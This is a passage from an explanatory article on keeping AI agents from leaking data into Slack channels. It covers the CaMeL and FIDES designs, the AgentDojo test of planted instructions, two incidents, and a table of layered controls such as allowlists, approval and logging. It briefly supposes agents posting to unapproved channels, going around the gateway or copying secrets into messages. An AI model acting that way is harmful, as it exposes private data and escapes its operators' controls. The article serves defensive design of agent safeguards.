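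The most serious drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. Each source it reads can only reduce the number of people who may see its output. Suppose each source has a 90% chance of being open to every member of the intended channel. If these chances are independent, an agent that has read 10 sources may post its result 0.9¹⁰ or 35% of the time. If it used only two of them for the message, counting just those two would raise the figure to 81%. But nobody can be sure that a text a language model has read didn't influence what it writes, so a cautious rule has to count all ten.

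Two research designs from 2025 address this by keeping data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside data. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts the information the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks each value's origin and permitted readers, and checks them before every tool call. FIDES, from Microsoft, labels data by who may read it and how far it can be trusted. It can store the result of a tool call under a variable name, so the planning model can pass the result on without reading it.

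Researchers test designs like these on AgentDojo, which uses simulated tasks, including some in a Slack workspace, to measure whether planted instructions can take over an agent. Since nobody has reported an attacker in the incidents at XMTP Labs or Meta, a good result on AgentDojo would be only indirect evidence that a design prevents such accidents.

Labels that limit who can read a message wouldn't have helped at Meta, because employees on the forum were presumably allowed to read technical advice. A trust label could have marked the answer as unverified and stopped another program from acting on it automatically. But a person acted on it, and software can't make a person heed a label.

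A company can get part of the benefit without labelling anything. Slack doesn't allow a code channel to be opened from a channel shared with another organisation, which is a crude information-flow rule based only on the type of channel. Companies can make similar rules for their agents. The most useful is probably to stop an agent with access to private data from posting where others can read, and from sharing files, memory or messages with an agent that can post there. After the leak, Mac disconnected all his personal accounts from his agents, which enforces the same separation but meant losing the finance agent altogether.

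### A layered arrangement for the deployment agent

The deployment agent doesn't need all of these controls. It posts short messages about one subject in two channels, so the company can rely on simple, strict rules and have people review only the exceptions. The table lists a reasonable set of controls and the failure each one catches.

| Layer | Setting | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Slack membership | Bot token that can't post in or join other channels; the bot belongs only to #deploys and #agent-output | The gateway breaks, or the agent goes around it |
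| Posting restriction in Slack | Only chosen people can post in #announcements and #general | Somebody invites the bot to one of them |
| Tool rules in the gateway | Only the message-sending tool is available | The agent tries to schedule a message, share a file or open a group message |
| Channel allowlist in the gateway | The IDs of the two channels | The model chooses another channel that the bot has since joined |
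| Audience check in the gateway | Refuse if outsiders can read the channel or its membership has doubled | Acme or the sales department joins #deploys |
| Message template for #deploys | Service, version and number of rollbacks, checked against the deployment system | The model copies in a password or a customer's name, or gets a fact wrong |
| Scan of #agent-output | Block known formats of keys and passwords | The model includes a recognisable secret in a longer summary |
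| Rate limit | Ten posts an hour, counted across both channels | The agent repeats itself |
| Approval | An engineer confirms any longer summary that names a customer | A sensitive message that no pattern matches |
| Log and alerts outside the agent | Report every refusal, and any deployment without a summary | A layer blocks useful posts, and nobody notices |

The gateway should apply the tool rules and the allowlist before it requests approval, so that engineers never review posts the policy would refuse anyway.

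Seven of the ten layers, including the approval step, depend on the gateway, so one fault there could disable all seven. The two restrictions in Slack would still work. The log should record what appears in Slack as well as what passes through the gateway. Otherwise, a post that bypassed the gateway would leave no entry.

If the company can set up only some of these controls, the Slack membership, the tool rules and the allowlist should come first. They take perhaps an afternoon and need little attention later. The template should come next, because it is the only layer that checks whether a summary is true. The approval step can wait until the agent writes longer messages, and full information-flow labels would be excessive for a single agent that reads only deployment records.

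The company would need a different set of controls for the help agent. That agent answers in hundreds of channels and draws on many documents, so no template would fit its messages and no engineer could approve them all. Restricting what it can read would do more than any rule about where it posts. If it can read only documents that every employee may see, it can't reveal a confidential one to an employee in any channel. It should still stay out of channels with customers or contractors. It could also still give bad advice, as the agent at Meta did. The company may accept that risk for questions about laptops and expenses, but it would be safer to have the agent refer people to the security team when they ask who can see customers' data.
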